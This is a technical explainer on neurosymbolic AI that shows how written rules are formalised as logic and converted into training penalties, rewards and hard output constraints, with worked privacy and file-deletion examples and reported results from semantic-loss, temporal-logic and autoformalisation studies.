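# Turning logical constraints and rules into training penalties and rewards

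## What it means to train a model on a rule

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs are acceptable. Networks are usually trained on examples, such as images with labels or questions with good answers. A rule can cover cases that nobody has collected as examples. Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, the field that joins neural networks with formal logic, have developed several ways to train on rules. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022), a survey of this work, gives three reasons to do so: better performance, less need for data, and guaranteed compliance where safety depends on it. Guaranteed compliance is the hardest to achieve, and most training methods do not provide it.

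### Loss, gradient, policy and reward

A loss is a number that measures how bad a model's output is, with values near zero for good outputs. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. A parameter doesn't change when its entry in the gradient is zero, which causes much of the difficulty of training on rules.

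In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and its environment returns a number called the reward. Training does not require a correct output for each input. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The standard goal, also used in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. For a language model, the prompt is the situation, and the whole answer can count as one action. Training then looks for the parameters that give the highest average reward over prompts and sampled answers.

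### Two rules, written as logic

Take two written rules that a developer might want an AI assistant to follow.

Rule A: "If a request asks for another person's private data, decline it."

Rule B: "Do not delete a file until the user has confirmed."

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false of an output or a situation. Rule A needs the propositions *private* ("the request asks for another person's private data") and *decline* ("the answer declines the request"). Connectives build formulas from propositions: ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and → means "if–then". Rule A becomes *private* → *decline*, with *private* as the antecedent and *decline* as the consequent. Most of the work that Giunchiglia and colleagues survey uses rules of this form. In their example, a classifier that labels an image "shark" must also label it "fish".

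A truth assignment picks true or false for every proposition, and it satisfies a formula if the formula comes out true under it. Two propositions allow four assignments:

| private | decline | private → decline |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | satisfied |
| true | false | violated |
| false | true | satisfied |
| false | false | satisfied |

Only one row fails. An assistant that declines everything, requests for a cake recipe included, satisfies Rule A perfectly.

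Rule B needs more than one such table. *Delete* and *confirm* are propositions too, but their truth values at a single step don't determine whether the assistant kept the rule. A deletion at step nine follows the rule if the user confirmed at step four, but breaks it if the user didn't confirm until step ten. A trace, the sequence of states or events in one run, satisfies or violates Rule B. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a labelling function that takes each step of a run and returns the propositions true at that step. Each step then has its own truth assignment, and the formula has to relate these assignments across time.

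With either rule, the work follows the same chain:

written rule → propositions → formula → score → parameter update

Someone writes the rule, chooses the propositions and writes the formula. A procedure then uses the formula and the model's output to compute a single number, called the score. Training uses the score as a loss or a reward.

A rule's meaning can change at any of these arrows, even in a toy case. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate text into formulas, and illustrates the task with a rule for a car, (green ∧ clear) → forward. The paper explains this as meaning that the car "can move forward" when the light is green and the road is clear. But the formula excludes the case in which the light is green, the road is clear and the car stays put, so it turns a permission into a requirement.

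### Why a true-or-false check gives no gradient

Suppose a request asks for private data, and the model gives declining a probability of 0.30. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the model does not decline, so the check returns "violated" and the loss is 1. If a small change to the parameters raises the probability to 0.31, the decision and the loss stay the same. The slope of the loss is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where the loss jumps to 0 and the slope is undefined. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (Yang, Lee and Park, 2022) gives this as a main reason the field needed special methods, since training with a naive true-or-false loss leaves the network's weights unchanged.

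One solution is to make the score differentiable by replacing the check with arithmetic that changes smoothly with the probabilities. The simplest choice here is 1 minus the probability of declining. This score falls from 0.70 to 0.69 after the nudge, which gives gradient descent a direction to follow. Longer formulas need an arithmetic operation for each logical connective, and the choice of operation affects what the model learns.

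The logical machinery can stay discrete, and *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the opposite belief among the field's misconceptions. Training needs a gradient with respect to the network's parameters, and a non-differentiable solver may still supply probabilities or corrected labels from which that gradient can be computed. Yang and colleagues instead use a straight-through estimator, which keeps the hard threshold when computing the loss but substitutes the slope of a smooth function when computing the gradient. Strictly speaking, that gradient is wrong, but their networks learned from constraints with few or no labels.

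The other way round leaves the check alone and uses it as a reward on sampled behaviour. Sample an answer, run the check, give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and adjust the parameters so that passing answers become more likely. The check still jumps, but the frequency of passing answers varies smoothly with the parameters. A policy that declines with probability 0.30 earns an average reward of 0.30, and the nudge raises it to 0.31. In symbols, for a reward R and an answer y to a prompt x under the policy π:

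gradient of average R = average of [ R(x, y) · gradient of log π(y | x) ]

Training with the reward requires differentiating only the policy's log-probability. In this small example, the average reward equals 1 minus the smooth loss above, so maximizing the reward and minimizing the loss use the same gradient, up to sign. The loss method computes that gradient from the probabilities, and the reward method estimates it from samples.

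Sampling gives noisy estimates. Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024), in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, recommend it where the logic is discrete, but warn that its high variance may mean significantly more iterations. A yes-or-no reward can also give no signal. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) points out that if all the answers pass, or all fail, every reward equals the average and the learning signal is zero. This happens often when the rewarded behaviour is rare. If a model is rewarded for declining but declines only 1% of the time, sampling eight answers per prompt produces an all-failing group on about 92% of prompts.

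The remedy in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* is to score each pass +1 and each failure −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, recommends a continuous reward wherever possible, which restores the smooth score. Many instructions have no exact check. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training language models with graded rewards, notes that a single pass or fail is too coarse for an answer that may meet some requirements and miss others.

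### Penalties and hard constraints

A rule is rarely the only thing that counts in training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add the rule's score to whatever loss the model already has:

total loss = existing loss + w · rule score

Here w is a weight that the developer sets. A score used this way is a penalty. It makes breaches rarer but does not rule them out, since training will favour a breach that lowers the existing loss by more than it raises the weighted penalty. With w = 0.5, a breach that adds 1.0 to the rule score adds 0.5 to the total loss. If disclosing the data lowers the existing loss by 0.6, the total still falls. With a larger w, a breach must lower the existing loss by more before training favours it, but Marra and colleagues stress that even a model that complied throughout training is not guaranteed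 to comply on future inputs. The same holds for rewards.

A hard constraint acts at the moment of output. In the version that Bortolotti and colleagues use, a layer on top of the network gives zero probability to every combination of outputs that violates the formula, then rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Imagine a network that predicts both propositions of Rule A and gives these probabilities:

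| Combination | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| private, decline | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| private, not decline | 0.56 | 0 |
| not private, decline | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| not private, not decline | 0.18 | 0.41 |

A breach is now impossible, whatever the parameters. But the probability of *private* has dropped from 0.80 to 0.55, so some of the compliance comes from a lower estimate that the data is private. A designer who wants to prevent this has to fix *private* as a given before the layer acts.

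Does the compliance stay in the network if the layer comes off after training? Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, tried this with their own constraint layer, on a task where a network receives a map from the game Warcraft II and outputs a path from one corner to the opposite one. These are the shares of valid paths:

| Set-up | 12×12 maps | 30×30 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5% | 6.4% |
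| Layer in training, then removed | 60.5% | 9.4% |
| Layer in training and in use | 100% | 100% |

A network trained with a layer that corrects its output keeps hardly any of the rule in its own parameters. When the layer was added to a network trained without it, 78.3% of paths on the small maps had the minimum total weight, compared with 78.7% when the network was trained with the layer. This is weak evidence against penalties, because training does little to build the rule into the parameters when a layer corrects the output, whereas a penalty acts on the parameters directly. Xu and colleagues found that their penalty made networks considerably better at predicting structured outputs such as paths.

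A model can also follow a rule and still give the wrong answer. On the 30×30 maps, every path from the full CASPER system was valid, but only 12.1% were lowest-cost paths. Dickens and colleagues report a similar result on video from road vehicles, with 243 logical requirements such as never labelling a traffic light both red and green. A plain object detector met all the requirements in 27.5% of frames. Enforcing them raised this to 100%, but the detector's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, rose only from 0.457 to 0.461 in a single run.

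Hard constraints also have drawbacks. A layer that enforces them needs the propositions as explicit outputs of the network, and a language model has no output unit for "the answer declines the request", which is a judgement about a whole text. The layer also needs a formula that a computer can process in reasonable time. Semantic probabilistic layers, an earlier exact method, timed out even on the 12×12 maps, and the computation CASPER needs for preparation grows exponentially with how tightly the constraints bind the outputs together. Bortolotti and colleagues observe that if a formula wrongly excludes a correct output, a layer makes that output impossible, while a penalty only biases training. The layer guarantees only that outputs satisfy the formula, which may not capture what its author meant.

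Programs outside the network can also enforce a rule. Marra and colleagues describe shields, which check an agent's proposed actions and block or repair the ones that break a specification. A shield would be a sensible first measure for Rule B, since a few lines of code can refuse every delete command until the log contains a confirmation for that file. Training would still help, because an agent that is repeatedly blocked gets little done. Rule A is harder to enforce with a shield, because something must first judge whether the data is private.

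### Which method suits which rule

The four main methods for training a model on a rule all work through scores, so none of them can rule out breaches on its own. For this reason, *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026), a paper on building constraints into generative models, classes two of them, semantic loss and logic tensor networks, as soft training signals. Semantic loss penalises the probability of breaking a rule and suits rules like Rule A, where a formula links a fixed set of yes-or-no outputs. Logic tensor networks suit general rules that cover many individuals ("for every request and every person…"), especially when a property such as "sensitive" can be partly true. Signal temporal logic rewards the margin by which a rule is kept, so it suits measured quantities and time limits, such as "stay two metres from pedestrians" or a stricter Rule B under which a confirmation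 expires after sixty seconds. Reward machines suit Rule B as it stands, because the right reward for a deletion depends on what happened before it.

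## Turning a written rule into a formula

To turn a rule into a formula, a designer chooses the propositions, defines when each one is true, picks a logic, writes the formula, and tests it on cases where the right verdict is already clear. One pass is rarely enough, because a wrong verdict often means revising the propositions.

### Two formulas for Rule A

Rule A reads: "If a request asks for another person's private data, decline it." The formula *private* → *decline* leaves open what makes *private* true. A designer who wants something easier to check might replace it with two propositions:

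- *personal*: "the request asks for the address, health or finances of a named person other than the user"
- *public*: "the information is already in a public record"

Order in time plays no part here, so propositional logic, which has only the connectives introduced above, is enough. But two careful designers could still write different formulas:

Broad formula: *personal* → *decline*

Narrow formula: (*personal* ∧ ¬*public*) → *decline*

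The broad formula treats data as private if it concerns someone's private life, while the narrow one does so only if other people can't already look it up. Both fit the ordinary meaning of "private".

Suppose a user asks for the home address of a self-employed electrician who works from home, and the address appears in a public business register. *Personal* and *public* are both true. The assistant must decline under the broad formula but may answer under the narrow one. Whoever wrote the rule has to decide which formula is right, because logic can't determine it. They may never have thought about the question before seeing the case.

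The designer must also choose how to interpret "decline it". Suppose a user asks for a party invitation to a colleague, with the colleague's home address at the top, and the assistant writes the invitation but leaves the address blank. This answer breaks the rule if *decline* means refusing the whole request, but complies if the designer replaces *decline* with ¬*disclose* ("the answer does not reveal the data").

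### Rule B and the word "until"

Rule B, "Do not delete a file until the user has confirmed", needs a logic that deals with order. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual connectives. With U for "until", the obvious translation is:

¬*delete* U *confirm*

Under the standard definition of U, the formula ¬*delete* U *confirm* holds if *confirm* becomes true at some step and *delete* is false at every step before it. If the user never confirms and the assistant deletes nothing, the trace violates the formula even though the assistant followed the rule. The weaker operator W doesn't require *confirm* to become true, so ¬*delete* W *confirm* also holds if *delete* stays false for the whole run.

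The weaker version still has a fault, since one confirmation for any file permits every later deletion. To repair it, the designer needs a separate pair of propositions for each file *f*:

¬*delete_f* W *confirm_f*, for every file *f*

Four short runs show how the formulas differ:

| Run | Right verdict | U, any file | W, any file | W, each file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User confirms file 1, assistant deletes file 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
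| No confirmation, no deletion | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Assistant deletes file 1, user then confirms it | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| User confirms file 1, assistant deletes file 2 | fail | pass | pass | fail |

A designer who tested only runs with one file and one confirmation would have approved all three formulas. Even with the last formula, if someone restores a deleted file, the old confirmation still covers it, and only the rule's author can say whether that is acceptable.

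### What to do and what counts

Rules A and B are regulative norms, which direct behaviour through obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Constitutive norms define what counts as what. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) takes this distinction from the philosopher John Searle and illustrates it with a chain of two norms: signing a contract makes someone an employee (constitutive), and employees may enter the office (regulative).

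The dispute over the electrician concerns a constitutive norm. It is easier to see, and to change, if the designer writes that norm separately:

Constitutive: *private* ↔ (*personal* ∧ ¬*public*)

Regulative: *private* → *decline*

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". With a one-way arrow from right to left, we could use the definition to show that data is private, but not that it isn't.

Language models don't always keep a rule separate from the definitions of its terms. When Wiles asked GPT-4 to translate "Every man is obliged to run", the resulting code treated anyone it was applied to as a man, without checking. This causes trouble when the definition of "man" changes, because every rule that mentions men then needs editing. A developer who made the same mistake in thirty rules about private data would have to edit all thirty whenever the definition of private data changed.

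Most of the difficulty is in the constitutive norms. The regulative part of Rule B fits on one line, but applying it requires knowing whether "sure, tidy up that folder" counts as confirming and whether overwriting a file counts as deleting it. Definitions also depend on other definitions, as *personal* depends on what counts as a named person. At some point the designer has to stop defining terms and leave the judgement to a person or to a trained model, which may have learned the wrong meaning.

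Experience with legal texts supports this. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. When they worked separately, their versions matched in meaning on about 50% of the terms and 3% of the rules. After they settled on a common set of terms, agreement rose to 85% on terms and 26–53% on rules. A shared vocabulary removed a good part of the disagreement, but the coders still wrote different rules about half the time or more.

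The Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, for example, has a clause close to Rule A. It tells some suppliers not to disclose personal information about a complaint "except as required to manage a Complaint" with the industry's ombudsman, or with the consumer's express consent. Horner and colleagues gave their models an example formalisation of this clause in which a request from the ombudsman creates an obligation to disclose. Another coder could reasonably read the same words as only allowing disclosure. The formalisation also treats *personal information* as a single proposition and leaves its definition for elsewhere.

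### Can a language model write the formula?

Bortolotti and colleagues built auto-nesy-bench, released in October 2026, to test this. It has 18 tasks, including sudoku, adding handwritten digits and labelling road scenes. For each task, a language model receives an English description and writes a formula, either directly or as a short program that generates one. The benchmark supplies the propositions and their meanings, so it doesn't test whether the model can choose them. Some tasks contain constitutive norms, such as a severity code that depends on the number of findings in a chest X-ray, but the description states the definition, so the model only has to write it as a formula.

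The score compares the truth assignments that satisfy the model's formula with those that satisfy an expert's. Suppose the expert wrote the broad formula for Rule A and the model wrote the narrow one. Of the eight possible assignments to three propositions, six satisfy the broad formula, and those six and one more satisfy the narrow one. Precision is the share of assignments satisfying the model's formula that also satisfy the expert's, here 6/7. Recall is the share of assignments satisfying the expert's formula that also satisfy the model's, here 6/6. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.92.

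The one extra assignment is the case where the electrician's address is given out on request, so the result is worse than it looks. The count weights every assignment equally, regardless of how often it comes up in practice or how much harm it does.

gpt-oss-120b averaged an F1 of 0.786 over ten combinations of prompt and output format, the highest of the eleven models. With its best combination it reached 0.984, and gemma4-31b reached 0.991, so much of the shortfall came from the choice of prompt and format. All eleven models were open-weight, so the results don't show how well the strongest closed models would do.

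Detailed descriptions of the rule also worked better than short ones, with an F1 of 0.455 compared with 0.330, averaged over models and formats. For the addition task, the short description says only that the sum must equal the first digit plus the second. The detailed one adds that each digit must have exactly one value. A person would assume this, but "the first digit is 3" and "the first digit is 4" are separate propositions, and without the extra sentence a formula can allow both to be true. Written rules for AI assistants contain many similar omissions because their authors write for people.

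### Strict, permissive and incomparable errors

A formula can be wrong in three ways. A permissive formula accepts everything the expert's formula accepts, and also some outputs the expert's formula rejects. A strict formula rejects everything the expert's formula rejects, and also some outputs the expert's formula accepts. Two formulas are incomparable if each accepts something the other rejects. The "W, any file" formula is permissive compared with the file-by-file version of Rule B. The "U, any file" formula is incomparable with that version, because it rejects a harmless run and accepts the deletion of an unconfirmed file.

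Recall was generally higher than precision on auto-nesy-bench (0.838 against 0.796 for gpt-oss-120b), so the models' formulas tended to permit too much. Bortolotti and colleagues then trained networks with the formulas as hard constraints in an output layer. With detailed descriptions and the best settings, gpt-oss-120b matched the expert's formula exactly on 16 of the 18 tasks, and the networks' average F1 was less than 0.03 below that of networks trained with the expert's formulas.

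The larger errors had very uneven effects. These examples come from two tasks, one about whether two images of coloured shapes share a pattern and one about classifying objects:

| Task | Model and description | Accepted outputs, relative to the expert's formula | Change in network's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | qwen3-8b, detailed | 2% | −0.11 |
| Shapes | olmo3-32b-think, short | 2% | −0.26 |
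| Shapes | gpt-oss-120b, short | 2% | −0.36 |
| Objects | olmo3-32b-think, short | about 19 times as many | −0.07 |
| Objects | qwen3-8b, short | about 20 times as many | −0.06 |

The formulas for the shapes task kept only 2% of the valid outputs, and the layer made the other 98% impossible. Semantic loss, which Bortolotti and colleagues also tried, would only penalise those outputs.

The formulas for the objects task are very permissive, but they did hardly any damage. Networks trained with exactly correct formulas lost just as much F1 on that task. The networks probably learned to avoid the extra outputs the formulas allow from the correct labels on the training images. Labels can't make up for a permissive formula when someone uses a rule because there are no labelled examples. For example, if a formula for Rule A leaves out medical records and the training data has no requests for them,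 nothing else will teach the model to decline those requests.

Incomparable errors can defeat the purpose of a hard constraint. On the road-scene task, the layer correctly enforced the formula that qwen3-8b wrote from the short description, but essentially all of the network's predictions broke the expert's formula.

A network can train badly even when its formula has the right meaning. On sudoku, formulas written from short descriptions were logically equivalent to the expert's, but F1 was 0.23 to 0.49 lower with them. The layer compiles each formula into a circuit whose parameters the network produces. Equivalent formulas can compile to circuits with different structures, so the network may have to produce a different number of parameters for each, which may explain the drop.

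### Translating rules about time

*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) translates sentences into temporal logic in two steps. A small language model first marks the words that name propositions, a step known as lifting. Another model then translates the sentence with placeholders standing in for those words. The robot command "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" becomes ◇(*red_room* ∧ ◇*green_room*), where ◇ means "eventually".

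After 2,000 training examples, the system translated 99.6% of commands correctly on average over three datasets. But the datasets contain few distinct formulas, from 39 in the smallest to 188 in the largest, so the formulas for most test commands probably also appeared in the training data. When English and colleagues left one dataset out of training, accuracy on it was 63.2%, 41.1% or 21.2%, depending on which one they left out. Earlier methods that prompted GPT-4o-mini without training scored between 65% and 79%.

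Lifting was the easier half. A model trained to do it on one dataset was right on more than 97% of commands from the other two. But robot commands state their propositions explicitly, and a phrase like "the red room" needs much less interpretation than one like "private data".

Time limits and measured quantities make translation harder. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes signal temporal logic, and the model scored 68.4% and 59.9% on two datasets. The scoring compares formulas token by token, so it can mark down a correct formula that is written differently. The paper's examples of errors, from a model without the reinforcement learning, include a formula that is too permissive and one that is too strict. In the first, the requirement was that a signal "remains" below 0.3 for a period, but the model wrote "eventually", so a single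 dip would be enough. In the second, the rear brake had to activate if the radar detected an obstacle and the car was in reverse. The model dropped the condition about reverse gear, so a car driving away from an obstacle would also have to brake.

### Translating legal text

Horner and colleagues tested language models on translating the telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic. This logic marks a conclusion as obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and lets one rule override another when they conflict. Rule A becomes *private* ⇒ obligatory *decline*. The logic can also express "may", which propositional logic cannot. Nobody can breach a permission, so there is nothing to penalise, and a permission matters for training only as a limit on some prohibition.

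The best set-up, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 0.74 for rules that fully matched the expert's. Across all set-ups, the highest precision was 80.56% and the highest recall was 69.23%. These figures probably understate the quality of the translations, because the scoring counted valid rules as errors if the expert had left them out. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better.

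In the comparison with the expert's version, the models marked obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly every time, but they did worse at choosing propositions. When one model chose the propositions and another wrote the rules, changing the model that wrote the rules made little difference. Models also gave the same proposition different names in different clauses, such as *resolveIn15Days* and *resolvedBy15Days*. A program treats these as unrelated, so a conclusion drawn under one name never triggers a rule that uses the other.

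The code allows a supplier to close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the supplier has followed certain other clauses. A model translating this rule listed each of these permissions correctly but left out the general prohibition on closing complaints. The resulting translation forbids nothing, so a score based on it would never penalise a supplier. Rule B's "do not delete until" has the same structure, and a translator can make the same mistake by writing only that deletion is permitted after confirmation.

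### Testing the formula

Faulty formulas often look right. When Wiles tested GPT-4 on four legal statements, three translations ran without errors and seemed correct but encoded the wrong norm. The test was one session with a model from January 2024, so it doesn't measure how often current models fail, but it does show how such errors get past a reviewer.

One statement said that people without a tie, or with blond hair, ought to leave the room, but it was translated into code that gave everyone this obligation. The code came with four test cases, and in three of them the person should have left. Only the fourth, a person with a tie and no blond hair, could expose the fault, and Wiles overlooked the wrong result at the time. Another translation included a comment that a secretary would have no obligation, directly above output that gave her one. A third made a constitutive error, about what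 counts as distance. It measured the distance between two satellites along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above another counted as zero metres away.

A good test case is therefore one on which plausible formulas disagree, with the correct verdict written down before anyone runs the code. To find many of these cases, two people or two language models can each write a formula for the same rule using the same propositions, and a program can then list every truth assignment that satisfies only one of the formulas. For the broad and narrow versions of Rule A, the only such assignment is the one where the data is personal and public and the assistant doesn't decline. The rule's author can decide whether that case breaks the rule without reading the formulas.

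## Semantic loss, a penalty on the probability of breaking a rule

A formula is true or false of a definite output, but a network usually gives probabilities. One way to score the network is therefore to compute the probability that its outputs satisfy the formula. Xu and colleagues turn that probability into a loss, which they call semantic loss. It assumes a network with one output per proposition, where output *i* is the probability pᵢ that proposition *i* is true:

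semantic loss = −log Σ ( ∏ pᵢ · ∏ (1 − pᵢ) )

The sum runs over every truth assignment that satisfies the formula. For each assignment, the first product covers the true propositions and the second covers the false ones. Multiplied together, they give the assignment's probability if each truth value is drawn independently. The sum is the probability of satisfying the formula. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0 at a probability of 1, about 0.69 at 0.5 and about 4.6 at 0.01.

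Take the formula "exactly one of these three propositions is true", which applies to any classifier with three classes. Suppose the network's outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Satisfying assignment | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first is true | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
| Only the second is true | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Only the third is true | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.024 |

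The total is 0.582, so the loss is −log 0.582 = 0.541. The remaining 0.418 is the probability that either none or more than one of the propositions is true.

Reordering the outputs to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would leave the loss unchanged, because the formula treats all three alike. But the gradient favours the largest output. Raising the first output from 0.70 to 0.71 raises the probability of satisfaction by 0.0046, while raising the second from 0.20 to 0.21 lowers it by 0.0039. Gradient descent therefore pushes the largest output up and the others down, making the network more confident in the answer it already rated most likely.

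### Why this function

Xu and colleagues derive the definition from a list of axioms and prove that it is the only function that satisfies them all, up to a constant factor. The most important axiom for keeping a rule's meaning is monotonicity, which requires that a stricter formula never have a lower loss. For example, the broad version of Rule A, *personal* → *decline*, is stricter than the narrow version, which exempts public information. If the network gives *personal* 0.9, *public* 0.5 and *decline* 0.4, the broad formula holds with probability 0.46 and has a loss of 0.78, while the narrow one holds with probability 0.73 and has a loss of 0.31.

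Monotonicity also makes the loss independent of how a rule is worded. Two equivalent formulas are each at least as strict as the other, so their losses must be equal. A designer can write Rule A as "if private, then decline", "not private, or decline" or "never both private and not declined", and training will be the same.

Some of the other axioms connect the loss to ordinary training. A formula containing only the proposition *decline* must have the same loss as the label "decline", up to a constant factor. A formula that is always true must have zero loss. If two formulas share no propositions, the loss for both together must be the sum of their separate losses. The last axiom applies to two formulas that can't both be true. Their values of exp(−loss) must add up to the value for "one or the other".

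Under these axioms, the exponential of the negative loss behaves exactly like a probability, and the probability of each complete truth assignment must be the product in the definition. The last axiom already comes close to requiring a probability, which makes the theorem less surprising. But the theorem does show which axioms a designer would have to drop to use a different loss. For example, a designer who wants the network's outputs to depend on each other can't keep the axiom that separate losses add.

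### Fuzzy scores depend on the wording

Fuzzy logic, the main alternative, gives each proposition a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces each connective with an arithmetic operation. In the product version, "a and b" becomes ab, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. If a has degree 0.6, "a or not a" scores 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.76, even though it is always true, because the arithmetic treats "a" and "not a" as unrelated. Semantic loss gives this formula a probability of 1 and a loss of 0.

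The "exactly one" formula shows the same problem. We can write it as a list of cases ("only the first, or only the second, or only the third") or as a set of requirements ("at least one, and no two together"). These are the scores for outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, including a second fuzzy logic, named after Łukasiewicz, in which "and" is max(0, a + b − 1) and "or" is min(1, a + b):

| Score | List of cases | Set of requirements |
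|---|---|---|
| Probability, as in semantic loss | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| Product fuzzy logic | 0.542 | 0.615 |
| Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic | 0.400 | 1.000 |

The second wording gets a perfect Łukasiewicz score of 1.000 whenever the outputs add up to 1, as a classifier's usually do, so it gives no gradient. Xu and colleagues tried two Łukasiewicz encodings as alternatives to semantic loss and couldn't train usefully with either. One of them, as printed in their appendix, actually means "exactly two", so the failure is poor evidence against fuzzy logic in general.

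*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) describes product fuzzy logic as a probability calculation that ignores every dependency between the parts of a formula. The result is exact if the parts share no propositions. Otherwise it can be arbitrarily far off, although networks often learn well from it in practice.

### Counting satisfying assignments with circuits

The exact probability can take a lot of computation. A formula with 30 propositions has over a billion truth assignments, and each further proposition doubles the number. Adding up the probabilities of the satisfying assignments is called weighted model counting, and it is #P-hard, so a fast method for all formulas would also give a fast method for every problem in #P, a large class of counting problems. Dickens and colleagues point out that no network of polynomial size can compute this sum for every formula unless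 #P = P.

This is a result about the worst case, and many useful formulas are easy. The usual approach is to compile the formula once, before training, into a circuit that computes the probability by multiplication and addition. Take Rule A as "not private, or decline", and suppose the network gives *private* 0.80 and *decline* 0.26. Replacing "or" with addition gives 0.20 + 0.26 = 0.46. That is too high, because it counts the case "not private, and decline" twice. A compiler rewrites the formula so that its two halves exclude each other:

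¬*private* ∨ (*private* ∧ *decline*)

We can now replace "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition, which gives 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.26 = 0.408. This is the correct probability when the outputs are independent.

The replacement works for any circuit that meets two conditions. No two inputs to an "or" can be true at once, so addition doesn't count any case twice. The inputs to an "and" share no propositions, so their probabilities can be multiplied. One pass up the circuit computes the probability, and one pass down computes its derivative with respect to every network output. Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, and every training example can use the same circuit.

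However, the circuit itself may be enormous. Marra and colleagues warn that compilation can increase the size exponentially. The rules of 9×9 sudoku, for instance, consist of 810 requirements that two particular cells differ. Each is trivial to compile, but combining them makes the circuit grow so fast that, according to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, no exact compiler can handle the full puzzle. Rule A has too few propositions to cause this problem, but a rulebook with hundreds of rules about the same propositions might.

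When exact compilation fails, a designer can approximate the small circuits, approximate their combination, or treat the remaining parts as independent and multiply their probabilities. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* tests all three. It also introduces a method that approximates both the circuits and their combination with tensor trains, which store a huge table as a chain of small ones. On six tasks, this method estimated the probability orders of magnitude more accurately than earlier approximations did. The extra accuracy improved learning mainly on tasks where the parts of the formula interact closely, so a cruder estimate may be good enough when the rules are loosely connected.

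### The original experiments

Xu and colleagues first tested semantic loss in 2018 on images, few of which had labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they kept the labels of only 100 training images. Their formula required each image to show exactly one of the ten digits. An image without a label provides no ordinary loss, but the formula still applies to it, so the model can learn from it through semantic loss.

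| Training method, 100 labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 78.46% |
| Entropy regulariser | 96.27% |
| Semantic loss | 98.38% |
| Ladder network, the best earlier method | 98.94% |

The entropy regulariser rewards confident predictions without using a formula. It accounts for 17.8 of the 19.9 percentage points that semantic loss gained, so most of the improvement came from greater confidence on the unlabelled images. A confident wrong digit satisfies the formula as well as a confident right one, so the network has to learn which digit is right from the 100 labels. With all the labels, semantic loss made almost no difference (99.36%, compared with 99.34% without it), because the network already satisfied the formula.

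Paths and rankings are a better test of the logic, since many outputs have to fit together. In the path task, the network received a 4×4 grid with some connections missing, a start and a destination. It had to mark the connections on the shortest path, and the formula required the marked connections to form a path between the two points. In the ranking task, the network received a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to predict how that person ranked four others. It had 16 outputs, such as "item 2 is in third place", and only 24 of the 65,536 possible truth assignments are valid orderings.

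| Result on test data | Paths, plain network | Paths, semantic loss | Sushi, plain network | Sushi, semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the formula | 6.99% | 69.89% | 2.72% | 55.28% |
| Completely correct | 5.62% | 28.51% | 1.01% | 13.59% |
| Single outputs correct | 85.91% | 83.14% | 75.78% | 72.43% |

The penalty made valid paths ten times as common, but 30% of the paths and 45% of the sushi rankings still broke their rules. Accuracy on single outputs fell slightly, because the penalty competes with the loss that trains each output separately.

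The network also learned to produce valid paths much better than it learned to find the shortest one. About 41% of its valid paths were the shortest, compared with 80% of the few valid paths from the plain network.

Later results suggest that such large gains are unusual. In 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues used semantic loss with correct machine-written formulas, and it changed average F1 by at most 0.02. The gains came mostly from the tightest formulas, such as sudoku, where F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15. The researchers suggest that on the other tasks the networks had probably already learned to avoid invalid combinations from the ordinary loss, much as they did on MNIST with all the labels.

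### The independence assumption

The products in the definition treat the network's outputs as independent given the input. This limits the kinds of uncertainty the network can express while satisfying a rule.

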